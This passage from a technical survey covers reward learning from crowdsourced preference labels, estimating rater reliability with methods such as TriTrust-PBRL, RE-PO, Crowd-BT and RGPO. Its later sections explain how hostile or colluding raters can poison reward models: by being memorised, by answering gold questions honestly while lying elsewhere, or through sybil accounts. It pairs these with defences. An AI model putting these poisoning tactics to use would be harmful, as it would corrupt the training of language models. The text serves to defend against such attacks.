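Hosseini and colleagues fit signed trust together with a neural network. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from comparisons of simulated robots' movements, and most of it deals with problems that appear when trust and a flexible reward change at the same time. One problem is that doubling every α and halving every score gap leaves the predictions unchanged, so trust can drift upwards without limit. Another is that each α starts at 0.01, which would make the network's first updates a hundred times smaller. TriTrust-PBRL therefore passes each α through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, then divides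 the results by the largest in absolute size. As a result, the most trusted (or most distrusted) rater always has a value of 1 or −1, and every rater starts at 1.

Another problem is that random raters lose influence too slowly. A rater whose trust has fallen to 0.2 still has about a fifth of a reliable rater's influence on the scores. TriTrust-PBRL reduces this influence further by multiplying the reward loss by a second weight, proportional to the absolute value of the rater's trust. If three raters have trust 1 and one has 0.2, their weights are 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25, which cuts the weak rater's relative influence from a fifth to a twenty-fifth. A rater with trust −1 keeps full weight because that rater's labels are useful once inverted.

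But because these weights always average 1, training could lower the loss by shifting weight to the raters the network already fits best. Hosseini and colleagues prevent this by computing two losses. The first holds trust constant and trains only the network. The second holds the score gaps constant, leaves out the extra weight, and trains only trust. They then add the two losses, so that the network and trust each get their own update. The same precaution applies to any reliability weight that multiplies a loss from the outside.

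RE-PO has a more mundane difficulty. Its update calls for the average w over all of a rater's labels, and recomputing that after every change to a large language model would be very slow. Instead, it updates a running value from each small batch of training data:

new η = 0.9 × old η + 0.1 × (average w of the rater's labels in the batch)

When η = 0.7 and the model is 80% confident, one agreeing label in a batch raises the estimate to 0.720 and one disagreeing label lowers it to 0.667. The drawback of this shortcut is that older labels soon lose their influence. If each batch holds one label from a given rater, the running value carries about as much information as a plain average of 19 labels, even if the rater has given 180. That is sometimes enough to notice a rater who clicks at random, but far too little to rank decent raters. Cao and colleagues tried steps from 0.001 to 1 and chose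 0.1 as a compromise between slow and erratic updates. A builder could use the running value for training and compute full averages once at the end, before accusing any rater.

### When the network memorises the labels

All of these updates rely on false labels being hard to predict, but a large network can memorize individual training examples, including those with false labels. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overfitting to wrong labels as a general hazard of deep learning. Joint learning is especially vulnerable because it judges raters' reliability by how well the model fits their training labels.

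A rater might reverse every label on pairs that nobody else has labelled, where the better response's true reward is two points higher. A model that has learned only the general pattern gives this rater's labels an average probability of 12%, and η falls towards zero. But after several passes over the data, the network may have memorised the individual pairs and give each reported choice a probability of 95%. If η is 0.7 at that point, each false label gets w = 0.978. One full update then raises the rater's estimated reliability to 98%, and further updates bring it closer to 100%. Honest raters' estimates also approach 100%, so the estimates no longer separate honest raters from dishonest ones. With signed trust, the dishonest rater's α rises in the same way.

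If only one person labelled a pair, a network that memorises can fit a false label, because the pair's text identifies the rater just as well as a private vector would. The shared score then no longer protects against a lone liar. Having several raters label the same pair restores the protection, because the network can give that pair only one score gap. With three honest raters and one liar, the best plain fit gives the honest choice a probability of 75%, and the false label keeps a residual of 0.75 however large the network is.

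The defence also depends on lowering a malicious rater's η towards ½ before the network memorises that rater's labels. Once η reaches ½, the labels contribute no gradient to the scores, so training no longer fits the network to them. At η = 0.9, a label still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.4 on the score difference for any pair the model scores equally.

The recent evidence on reward learning is only suggestive. In one experiment with a simulated walking robot, Hosseini and colleagues trained a flip-probability model on the same reward network as TriTrust-PBRL. The robot's performance levelled off at about 850 points, then fell to roughly 700 near the end of training. The researchers do not give a cause. Gradual memorisation would produce this decline, but so could the changing data generated by the robot's behaviour.

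RE-PO gave most of the 227 MultiPref raters reliabilities close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Cao and colleagues take the tail as a sign that the method finds noisy raters. The cluster near 1 has several possible explanations. The raters may be good and disagree only on close pairs. The network may have fitted some of the noise, although MultiPref's four labels per pair should limit that. The starting value also matters, since raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the peak closer to 1. Reliabilities computed on the training data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

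A reward model can be accurate on new pairs even when its training residuals are no use for estimating rater reliability, because a big network may learn the general pattern well and also memorise the exceptions.

One remedy, which adds almost no computation, is to store the residuals from the first pass through the data and base the reliabilities on those alone. RE-PO computes w for each batch before it trains on that batch, so every first-pass weight comes from a model that has not yet trained on that label. This is no longer true from the second pass onwards. The earliest residuals come from a model that has learned little about the task, so it helps to start with a model that already has sensible preferences, as Cao and colleagues do, or to discard the residuals from the first part of the pass.

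Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out labels stops improving, ideally before the network has memorised much. Random errors in the held-out labels do little harm, because they lower every checkpoint's score by a similar proportion and leave the peak in about the same place. Coordinated false labels are worse, because they favour checkpoints that have learned to reproduce them. Czempin and colleagues (2025), whose method also learns a neural reward together with each rater's expertise, choose their checkpoint on trusted labels, as Hosseini and colleagues report. Early stopping also relies on networks learning the honest pattern first. In the recommender that Mu and colleagues poisoned, the fake users were the easiest to learn, so stopping early would have kept them and lost some honest users.

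Out-of-fold residuals address the problem more directly. The builder divides the raters into, for example, five groups, trains five models that each leave out one group, and judges each rater using the model that wasn't trained on that rater's labels. The liar in the example above would agree with this model on 12% of pairs instead of 95%, and η would be near zero. Other raters' labels on the same pairs can stay in the training data, since they are the evidence against which a rater should be judged. Accounts that may belong together should go into the same group, because otherwise each will help train the model used to judge the others. Training all five models takes about as much compute as four ordinary training runs, because each uses 80% of the data, though a smaller network may be good enough for judging raters. Honest raters will also have larger residuals than they had in training,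 so any cut-off has to be based on the out-of-fold results.

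## Deciding which raters count as reliable

Out-of-fold residuals show how far each rater departs from the reward model, but not whether the rater or the model is wrong. If the model has learned to prefer the worse responses, honest raters have larger residuals than dishonest ones, so the dishonest raters look more reliable.

### Two opposite fits for the same labels

In the signed-trust model, a rater's choice depends only on the product α · Δr. If response a leads by two points and a rater has trust α = 1, the model gives the rater an 88% chance of choosing a. If the sign of every score is reversed, so that b leads by two points, and the rater's trust becomes −1, the product is (−1) × (−2) = 2 and the chance of choosing a is still 88%. Reversing the signs of all the scores and all the trust values therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

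The flip-probability model has a matching symmetry, in which replacing every rater's η with 1 − η and reversing the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, a rater with η = 0.9 becomes one with η = 0.1. Shejole and colleagues describe this model as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one using the scores and the other using their negatives, so reversing the scores only swaps the two.

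Collecting more labels from the same raters can't settle which version is right, because both versions would predict the new labels equally well. The choice matters because a developer who trained a language model on the reversed scores would teach it to write the answers that honest raters liked least. The Dawid–Skene model has the same problem. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers can resolve it by assuming that every rater is right more often than wrong, but an attacker would violate that assumption.

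### What shared pairs can settle

Hosseini and colleagues prove how much the labels can determine apart from this reversal. Their theorem ignores raters with zero trust and sets two conditions on the rest:

- The comparisons must link all the responses. Two responses are linked if a rater has compared them, and a chain of such links must lead from any response to any other.
- Shared pairs must link all the raters. Two raters are linked if both have judged the same pair and its responses have different scores, and again a chain must lead from any rater to any other.

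If both hold, then for any two solutions that fit the labels equally well, one solution's scores are the other's multiplied by some positive or negative factor, possibly plus a constant, and its trust values are the other's divided by the same factor. TriTrust-PBRL fixes the largest absolute trust value at 1, so only the factor's sign and the harmless constant remain undetermined.

Shared pairs make it possible to compare raters' trust even when the lead is unknown. For example, if a rater chooses a over b 88% of the time, the product of trust and lead must be 2. That could mean a trust of 1 and a lead of two points, or a trust of 0.5 and a lead of four. If another rater chooses a on the same pair 27% of the time, that rater's product is −1, so the second rater's trust is minus half the first's.

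Preference data for language models almost always break the condition on responses, because raters don't compare answers to different prompts. This does little harm as long as shared pairs link the raters. The common factor then still holds everywhere, and each prompt gets its own added constant, which cancels when a developer compares two answers to the same prompt.

Breaking the condition on raters is much more serious. Suppose one person labels only cooking questions and another only medical ones. Reversing both the second person's trust and the scores of all the medical answers changes neither the probabilities nor the cooking scores. The sign of each unlinked group of raters can therefore be reversed independently. Because PRISM has no shared pairs, each of its raters would be a separate group.

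Shared pairs are enough to link two raters' trust values, but they aren't strictly necessary. If one rater compares response 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, and another compares 1 with 3, the trust values are still linked, because the lead of 1 over 3 must equal the lead of 1 over 2 plus the lead of 2 over 3. A builder who collects three or more responses per prompt can use this to link raters with little extra effort.

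A reward model also links raters more loosely, because one network scores every response. Fitting the cooking labels also changes the medical scores, and if clear, accurate answers win in both subjects, the network may learn one pattern and apply it to both. Hosseini and colleagues rely on this in their experiments, but describe it as an effect of training that their theorem doesn't cover. A flexible enough network could still learn to prefer bad answers only on medical questions.

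Ibrahim and colleagues review a related theory for classifiers trained on crowd labels. Under this theory, training with unlimited data can identify both the network's predictions and the raters' error rates if the answer to some items is certain and each class has raters who are expert at recognising it. Changing the training objective removes the need for experts. The names of the classes are still interchangeable, which is the sign problem again when there are only two classes.

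### How the starting point picks a side

Since the likelihood is the same for both versions, the outcome depends on where training begins. TriTrust-PBRL starts with every score at zero and every trust value equal. With no score gaps, the trust values do not change on the first step, so that step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with equal weights. On a pair where honest raters would choose the better response 88% of the time, each honest label pushes the scores the right way by 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38 on average. Each label from a fully opposed rater pushes them the wrong way by the same amount, and random labels cancel out. The scores therefore move first in the direction of the larger group, and the trust values then adjust to favour that group.

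If the reward model starts with large random gaps between responses, it ranks them before training has used any labels, and trust in the raters then depends on that random ranking.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both starts on simulated raters. They generated 500 artificial sequences of behaviour, scored them with a formula containing 16 hidden numbers, and had each rater label 256 pairs that no other rater saw. The learner knew the form of the formula but not the numbers. A run counted as correct if the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. These are the shares of correct runs over 200 random seeds:

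| Raters | Zero start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

The 62.5% success rate with three opposed raters follows from the row above it, so it isn't evidence of robustness to a hostile majority. Three opposed raters and one reliable rater produce the same kind of labels as three reliable raters and one opposed rater would if the true reward were reversed. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases, so it behaves the same way in both. With three reliable raters, the large start found the majority's side in 36% of runs and missed it in 64%. With three opposed raters, missing the majority's side counts as success, so the success rate should be about 64%, which is close to the 62.5% reported. Choosing a side at random would score 50% on both rows.

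The large start does worse than chance when most raters are reliable. When Hosseini and colleagues raised the typical starting gap from about 1.4 to 6 points in a separate sweep, success fell to 16% with one opposed rater and to zero with one random rater. This suggests that a large start drives the scores away from the majority. One possible cause is that the trust values change too fast. Every raw trust value starts at 0.01. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the first step against a large random reward is about −0.04 for every rater, since nobody's labels match it. All the trust values would then turn negative, and the reward would begin to learn the majority's labels in reverse. If this is right, a builder could prevent it by holding trust fixed until the scores have begun to reflect the labels.

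Ordinary neural networks usually start with smaller gaps. When the starting gap was at most half a point, at least 92% of runs reached the correct side for every mixture in the sweep where reliable raters outnumbered opposed raters.

The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposed raters in a group of ten, with 100 seeds for each. From a zero start, the method found the correct side in about 99% of runs across the 30 mixtures where reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and chose the wrong side when opposed raters were more numerous. From a large random start, it found the correct side in an average of only 57% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones. Random raters hardly affected which side the method chose, though many of them could make the result less clear when the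 other two groups were close in size. The method therefore needs reliable raters to outnumber opposed raters, but they don't have to be a majority of all raters.

These tests were easy in two respects. A formula with 16 numbers can't reverse its preferences for one rater's pairs alone, so it links the raters far more tightly than a large network would. Reliable and opposed raters were also equally consistent and gave equally many labels. In the first training step, a group's influence depends on its size, its consistency and how many labels each member gives. Suppose 60 honest raters choose the better response 75% of the time, and 40 liars following a script choose the worse one 95% of the time. If everyone gives the same number of labels, we can measure each group's influence by multiplying its size by its margin above 50%. The honest group gets 60 × 0.25 = 15 and the liars get 40 × 0.45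 = 18, so the liars outweigh the honest majority in the first step.

### A small amount of trusted information

When only one sign is in doubt, very little outside information can settle it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that, for raters with a fixed error rate, knowing one rater who is right more often than wrong is enough. A builder could include a few such raters, keep their trust values positive throughout training, and have them label some of the same pairs as the crowd. If they labelled only their own pairs, only the network would link them to the other raters.

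A trusted validation set, such as the one Czempin and colleagues used to choose a checkpoint, can serve the same purpose after training. Suppose a trusted person agrees with the correct scores on 75% of pairs. With 15 labels, there is about a 98% chance that most of their choices will match the correct scores rather than the reversed ones. If most of their choices disagree with the model's scores, the builder can change the sign of every score and every trust value without retraining. This takes fewer labels than checking raters individually, where separating a careful rater from a random one took at least 16 labels per rater.

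Reversing the sign of all the reward model's scores can't repair a model that is right about cooking and wrong about medicine, because the change affects both subjects. The builder therefore needs some trusted labels from each subject or group of raters that has little connection to the rest. Another option is to train the reward model on the trusted labels first, so that its starting point deliberately favours the reliable raters.

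### Gold questions

Gold questions are questions with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the task. If people split evenly on a pair, the builder can't learn anything about a rater from a wrong answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and about a hundred questions, and warn that using too few leaves the check open to attack.

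To find candidates, they rank pairs by how confident an existing reward model is. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Human experts can then remove doubtful pairs. The reward model must come from elsewhere, because one trained on ratings from the crowd under investigation may have learned the wrong preferences. Its most confident answers would then be wrong, and honest raters would fail.

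The pass mark should also allow for some errors, because a careful rater who gets each gold question right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

In an experiment with 90 paid raters, Liu and colleagues compared realistic gold questions of this kind with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared how accurately the ordinary questions were answered by raters who passed every check and by raters who failed at least one. The difference in accuracy was larger for the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying good raters.

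They also analyse what happens when raters know that a bonus depends on the check. If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. But a longer test also makes it safer for raters to relax until their accuracy is only just above the mark, so the uncertainty in who gets the bonus (its variance) shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The builder should therefore set the pass mark at the quality they want, because many raters will settle near it. The analysis covers effort from random clicking to full attention, but not raters who deliberately choose the worse answer.

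### When corrupt raters recognise the gold questions

A hostile rater who can spot the gold questions will answer those honestly and lie on the rest. Suppose 20 of a rater's 200 labels are on gold questions. A builder who sets η from the gold questions alone will put it near 1, and the reward model will learn from 180 false labels at nearly full weight. Without the gold questions, joint learning would have put η near zero, given a correct model and clear-cut pairs, because the rater's labels would match the model's preferences only about 10% of the time. It is safer to use gold questions to choose between the two versions of the scores, and to judge each rater on ordinary labels.

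Even then, the gold pairs should stay out of training. If most raters are liars but everyone answers the gold questions correctly, a network trained on the gold pairs can learn the reversed ranking elsewhere and still pass a test on those pairs. Holding them out means the network has to score them from what it learned on the ordinary pairs, so the test is more likely to reveal the reversal.

Raters who work together can find gold questions by comparing which questions they were given. If 20 of 10,000 questions are gold, and each account answers 10 gold questions and 90 ordinary ones, two accounts will share about five gold questions but on average fewer than one ordinary question. About 86% of the questions they share will therefore be gold. If 1,000 of the 10,000 questions were gold, only 10% of the shared questions would be gold, the same proportion as in the whole task, so the overlap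 would not help raters identify them.

The builder can also avoid the problem by waiting until all the labels are in, then having trusted people judge a random sample of ordinary pairs. Raters can't recognise these pairs as checks, because nobody has chosen them yet. If the builder also used gold questions, the later judgements can show whether a rater was much more accurate on those than on ordinary pairs. Honest raters will show some drop too, because gold questions are easier, so each rater's drop should be compared with that of other raters.

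### Limits on new accounts

Trusted answers protect against a hostile majority once it exists, but a platform can also make such a majority expensive to create. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes sybil fraud, in which a large number of fake workers compete for tasks. If accounts are free, a patient attacker can create enough of them to outnumber the reliable raters.

Because influence in the first training step depends on the number of labels, capping each new account's labels helps even if the platform can't identify the fakes. Suppose 60 established honest raters have given 180 labels each, and a new account may contribute only 20. An attacker who is as consistent as the honest raters then needs 540 accounts to match them, instead of 60 without the cap. The cap also slows honest newcomers, and does nothing against an attacker who buys or recruits established raters.

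### Guarantees against hostile raters

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a manager can find good items even when most raters are hostile. Raters score items individually, and at least a known share of them is reliable, meaning their errors are independent and their rankings roughly match the manager's. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager rates a small random sample of items after everyone else has finished.

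The method looks for groups of raters who favour the same items. Reliable raters must form one large group, and if they make up a fifth of the crowd, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager's own ratings show which group to believe. Two raters seldom score the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the missing ratings by fitting a simple pattern to the whole table, much as matrix factorisation does.

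When fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager's ratings are essential. An attacker could create fake raters who rate exactly as the honest ones do, but with the items shuffled. The two groups would be equally consistent, so no one could tell from the crowd's ratings which was honest. Reversing a reward model's scores is a simple case of the same problem.

Let s be the reliable share, b the share of items the manager wants to select, and e the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem promises success with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least of the order of

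1/(b s³ e⁴) for each rater

log(1/(s b e)) / (b e²) for the manager

Neither the number of ratings required from each rater nor the number required from the manager grows with the size of the crowd, provided there are about as many items as raters. But with s = 0.4, b = 0.5 and e = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, each rater would have to give about 312,000 ratings and the manager about 800. The average MultiPref rater gave 180 labels. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the task is possible than as a guide to how much data to collect. It also covers ratings of a fixed list of items, not comparisons used to train a network to score new ones.

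The algorithm in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) can estimate every worker's error rate without any trusted answers. At least n/2 + 2 of the n workers, or 52 out of 100, must be right more often than wrong and have the same error rate on every task. The remaining workers, the adversaries, may behave in any way, including colluding perfectly and having different error rates on different tasks.

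It does so from how often each pair of workers agrees. If two workers have error rates e₁ and e₂, they agree with probability

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c

where c is the covariance of their errors, a measure of how far they tend to go wrong on the same tasks. For an honest worker, c is zero with everyone else. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that a bare half of such workers isn't enough, by constructing a case with two solutions. In one, the first half of the workers are accurate and independent, and in the other, the second half are. Every worker beats chance in both solutions, so assuming that everyone is better than random would not settle the matter.

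The constant error rate fits preference labels poorly, because honest raters make more mistakes on close pairs. Their errors therefore tend to fall on the same pairs, and c is no longer zero. The result suits the flip-probability model only when every pair has a clearly better response. It also requires many shared tasks, because the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the guaranteed error requires agreement rates 16 times as precise, and hence 256 times as many shared tasks.

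*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that in principle needs only five honest raters for questions with two possible answers, however many adversaries there are. It requires that the adversaries ignore the honest raters' answers, and the number of adversaries it can tolerate depends on what additional information it has.

### Fraud labels as trusted information

GraphRfi's fraud labels serve the same purpose as gold questions and trusted raters. Without them, a consistent group of fakes could look more reliable than the honest users. A few dozen trusted preference labels might be enough where GraphRfi used thousands of labelled accounts, because GraphRfi has to learn to recognise fraud, while the preference models only need labels to establish which group of raters is honest.

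A wrong fraud label mainly protects one fake account and others like it, but if the trusted preference labels select the wrong side, every honest rater counts as opposed. So it makes sense to have several people check each trusted answer before collecting many more. An attacker can get a clean fraud label by escaping detection, as the missed fakes did in Lai and colleagues' experiments, but can't change answers that the builder's own staff supply after the labelling has ended.

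## What joint learning has achieved on preference data

Even when the scores correctly rank reliable raters above unreliable ones, joint learning is worth the effort only if it beats treating every rater alike. The possible gain depends on the mix of raters, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on it to compare with the experimental results.

In the signed-trust model, when two responses are close, a rater's labels lean towards the better one roughly in proportion to the rater's trust, α. Counting everyone's labels equally gives a signal proportional to the average trust. Multiplying each label by its rater's α gives the strongest signal relative to the noise, and the gain over equal weights is

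(average of α²) / (average of α)²

At a gain of 4, a method with equal weights needs four times as many labels to judge a close pair equally well.

| Crowd | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half with trust 1, half with trust 0.6 | 1.06 |
| Three reliable, one random | 1.33 |
| Five reliable, four random | 1.8 |
| Three reliable, one opposed | 4 |
| Five reliable, four opposed | 81 |

Joint learning should therefore help little with an ordinary crowd but a great deal with one that contains opposed raters. But the formula treats the trust values as known. A method that has to estimate them from the same labels will gain less and can even make the results worse.

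### Ranking a fixed set of items

The simplest test is to rank a fixed list whose correct order is known. Shejole and colleagues used two datasets for this. In FaceAge, 4,091 crowdworkers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people was older, and the people's real ages provide the answers. In the other dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, and standard reading levels provide the answers. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that a method puts in the right order:

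| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT (flip probability) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Signed trust, fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Signed trust, fitted by BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

BoRaEM corrects two pairs in every thousand on the face data. It probably had little to correct, because the dataset excludes workers who failed gold questions about people with very different ages. The passage data have no reported screening, and the gains there are larger (1.55 points for BoRaEM and 1.98 for Crowd-BT), even though each worker gave only about 19 judgements, compared with 61 on faces. The accuracies have no error margins, so Crowd-BT's lead on the smaller passage dataset may be chance. BoRaEM scores almost the same as gradient descent because both fit the same model, so its main advantage over gradient descent here is speed.

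Shejole and colleagues then added artificial raters to both datasets. They tried random choosers, raters who always picked the same side, malicious raters who inverted their answers, and an equal mixture of all three. On average, each artificial rater gave as many judgements as an original one. The largest attack added 80 artificial raters for every 100 original raters, so 44.4% of all raters were artificial.

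On faces, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse as the share of artificial raters rose. The signed-trust methods did best throughout, followed by Crowd-BT. On passages, BoRaEM and Crowd-BT again held up much better than plain Bradley–Terry.

Rater identity matters much more here than in the original crowds. Suppose the original raters choose the older of two people 80% of the time. If raters who choose at random are then added until they make up 44.4% of the crowd, the older person gets 67% of the labels. The right answer still has a majority, but establishing it takes more labels. If the added raters instead choose the younger person 80% of the time, the older person's share falls to 53%. If they always choose the younger person, it falls to 44%, and a plain fit reverses the order.

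Estimating reliability can also make rankings worse. In a simulation with 100 items and 500 raters, none of them opposed, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT when comparisons were scarce. The simulated trust values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so knowing them perfectly would have helped as much as collecting a third more labels. With as few as four comparisons per rater, the errors in estimating 500 extra numbers outweighed that benefit. A builder with a small, well-screened crowd may be better off with the plain model.

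A second simulation, with trust spread evenly between −1 and 1, raises a question about how Shejole and colleagues scored the results. Reliable and opposed raters are equally strong on average in this simulation, so the opposed raters should be stronger in about half of the random draws. In those draws, a method that starts by trusting everyone should rank the items in reverse. Yet the methods that model reliability scored well whenever data were plentiful. The researchers also report that BoRaEM performs identically on faces whether every rater's trust starts at 0.8 or −0.8, although by the sign symmetry the negative start should reverse the ranking.

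The code or the scoring may correct the direction of the ranking in a step that the paper doesn't describe. This matters most for the largest malicious attack. If the artificial raters in that attack were always wrong, the original raters would have to be right more than 90% of the time to outweigh them in an ordinary first fit. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check how the direction was chosen.

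### Learning a reward in simulated control

Unlike a ranking of fixed items, a reward model has to score behaviour that nobody has compared. Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust-PBRL on this harder problem in four simulated control tasks. They built it into PEBBLE, a system that repeatedly collects comparisons of a robot's movements, updates the reward model and trains the robot on the new reward. Errors can compound because a bad reward changes how the robot moves, and therefore which movements the raters see next.

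In three of the tasks, four simulated raters each labelled their own pairs. Three followed the true reward and one followed its reverse. With this mixture, knowing each rater's reliability could help as much as having four times as many labels. On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm sweeps a puck into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE with equal weights and MCP, which limits the damage from wrong labels without using the raters' identities, both stayed near zero. RIME, which looks for individual comparisons that seem wrong, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate.

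On Cheetah-Run, a simulated running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a return of about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of these rivals. PEBBLE's performance also fell sharply on a door-opening task where TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate. None of the rivals is designed for a rater who is always wrong, so these results are evidence only for using rater identity in some way, not for this particular method.

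When a random rater replaced the opposed one, every method learned Sweep-Into and the differences shrank. TriTrust-PBRL started more slowly than RIME on Sweep-Into but overtook it later. On Cheetah-Run, its advantage appeared only in the second half of training. The formula predicts this pattern, since the possible gain falls from 4 to 1.33.

A fourth task, Walker-Walk, used five raters and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues compared crowds that differed in only one rater, who was opposed in one crowd and random in the other. When the other four were two reliable and two random raters, and there were 500 comparisons in total, the return was 533 with the opposed rater and 263 with the random one. An opposed rater can therefore be more useful than a random one. With inversion, the crowd with the opposed rater has 3 units of signal, measured by the sum of α², and the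 other crowd has 2.

That pair of crowds is the most favourable example, though. Across all four such pairs, the crowd with the opposed rater did better in three, and its average advantage at 500 comparisons was 98 points. Without the example above, the average is about 41. The advantage across all four pairs fell to 36 points at 1,000 comparisons and had disappeared by 3,000. Each result is an average of only five runs, so the smaller differences may not be dependable. When opposed raters dominated the crowd, extra comparisons did not improve results as they did elsewhere.

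The researchers also added the parts of TriTrust-PBRL one at a time, using the crowd of two reliable, two random and one opposed rater. With trust values bounded and rescaled but no additional weight on the reward loss, the return levelled off at about 550. Adding the weight, which further reduces the influence of raters with low trust, raised it to about 950. Signed trust alone was therefore not enough, because the two random raters could still distort the learned reward.

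The flip-probability version on the same network learned more slowly. Its return was about 400 after 200,000 steps, when the full TriTrust-PBRL was already above 800, and it never caught up. The comparison somewhat favours signed trust, because the simulated raters had fixed trust values of 1, 0 or −1, as that model assumes. They also had no honest differences in taste and never lied selectively. Every rater in these experiments was simulated, so the results are evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold.

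Deep Crowd-BT, which Zhang and Kashima introduced in 2022, also learns a reward for control from a crowd, but from a fixed batch of recorded behaviour. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates the reliability of each comparison from the rater's identity, other raters' labels on the same pair, and the current reward model's prediction. The residual is therefore one of several sources of evidence, much as in GraphRfi, so a good result for the whole system would not show how much the residual contributed.

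### Training language models

The most widely applicable test of joint learning on language models is also the least informative about raters. Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and to three related methods. They trained Mistral, a model of 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3, one of 8 billion. They then measured performance on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's. The table gives win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers:

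| Training method | Mistral | Mistral with RE-PO | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO helped in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average and by 7.0 at most. Ordinary label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, helped more in two of them.

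The 7.0-point gain also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other choices of starting reliability or update speed for DPO on Mistral, and these gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points. The main experiments used the choice that scored best on this measure, so a builder who can't tune the settings against the final test should expect a smaller gain.

For the datasets behind this table, RE-PO used a single virtual rater, so it could not learn which raters were unreliable. The improvement must therefore come from giving less weight to individual labels that are unlikely under the model. The name of the Llama 3 dataset refers to ArmoRM, an automatic reward model, so those labels may not come from people.

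Some of those labels do look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text, given only as a number. The response labelled as preferred gave the right number, then invented further questions and got several of the answers wrong. The rejected response gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct. This is evidence that residuals can find bad labels, but it doesn't show much about whether they can find bad raters.

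In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO can recover a rater's reliability. They treated GPT-4o's choices as the correct answers, made copies of a preference dataset to represent different raters, and added known amounts of error to one copy. With one simulated rater, RE-PO's estimate closely followed the true reliability as the errors increased. With two, its estimate stayed steady for the unaltered rater and fell for the other.

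Those are favourable conditions. Each simulated rater labelled a whole dataset, far more than the 180 or so labels that an average MultiPref rater gave. The added errors also followed no pattern or strategy. The experiment measured only reliabilities, so it doesn't show whether better estimates led to a better language model.

MultiPref comes closest to the intended use because it has 227 identified human raters. On the same adjusted measure, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama 3. The gains were similar (2.7 and 4.1 points) with a different language model as judge. No rater in the dataset was known to be adversarial.

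It isn't clear that estimating a separate reliability for each of the 227 people produced these gains. With a single virtual rater, DPO had gained 7.0 points on Mistral and 3.3 on Llama 3, so telling raters apart brought no consistent advantage, though the training data also differed. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared reliability would have isolated the value of rater identity, but Cao and colleagues did not do this.

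### Estimating reliability before training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also used MultiPref, but estimated reliability without using the language model. Their method, RGPO, applies a version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm to the raters' votes. It estimates how often each rater would choose response a, response b or a tie when the true answer is a, b or a tie. A rater's reliability is their chance of giving the right answer, averaged over the three possible true answers. RGPO then picks the most probable answer for each pair of responses and drops the pair if that answer is a tie.

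During training, RGPO multiplies each remaining pair's loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. With the scaling constant at 1, a pair on which everyone agrees gets a weight of 0.88. If three of four equally reliable raters agree, the weight is 0.59, and an evenly split pair would still get 0.5. The weighting is therefore mild, and most of the selection comes from dropping ties.

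With DPO on Llama 3, RGPO raised the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.55% to 38.30%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With SimPO on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 rate from 73.09% to 80.05%. But two of the three training methods scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard when Huang and colleagues combined them with RGPO on Qwen2.5 and MultiPref.

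They also removed each half of the method in turn, for DPO on Llama 3:

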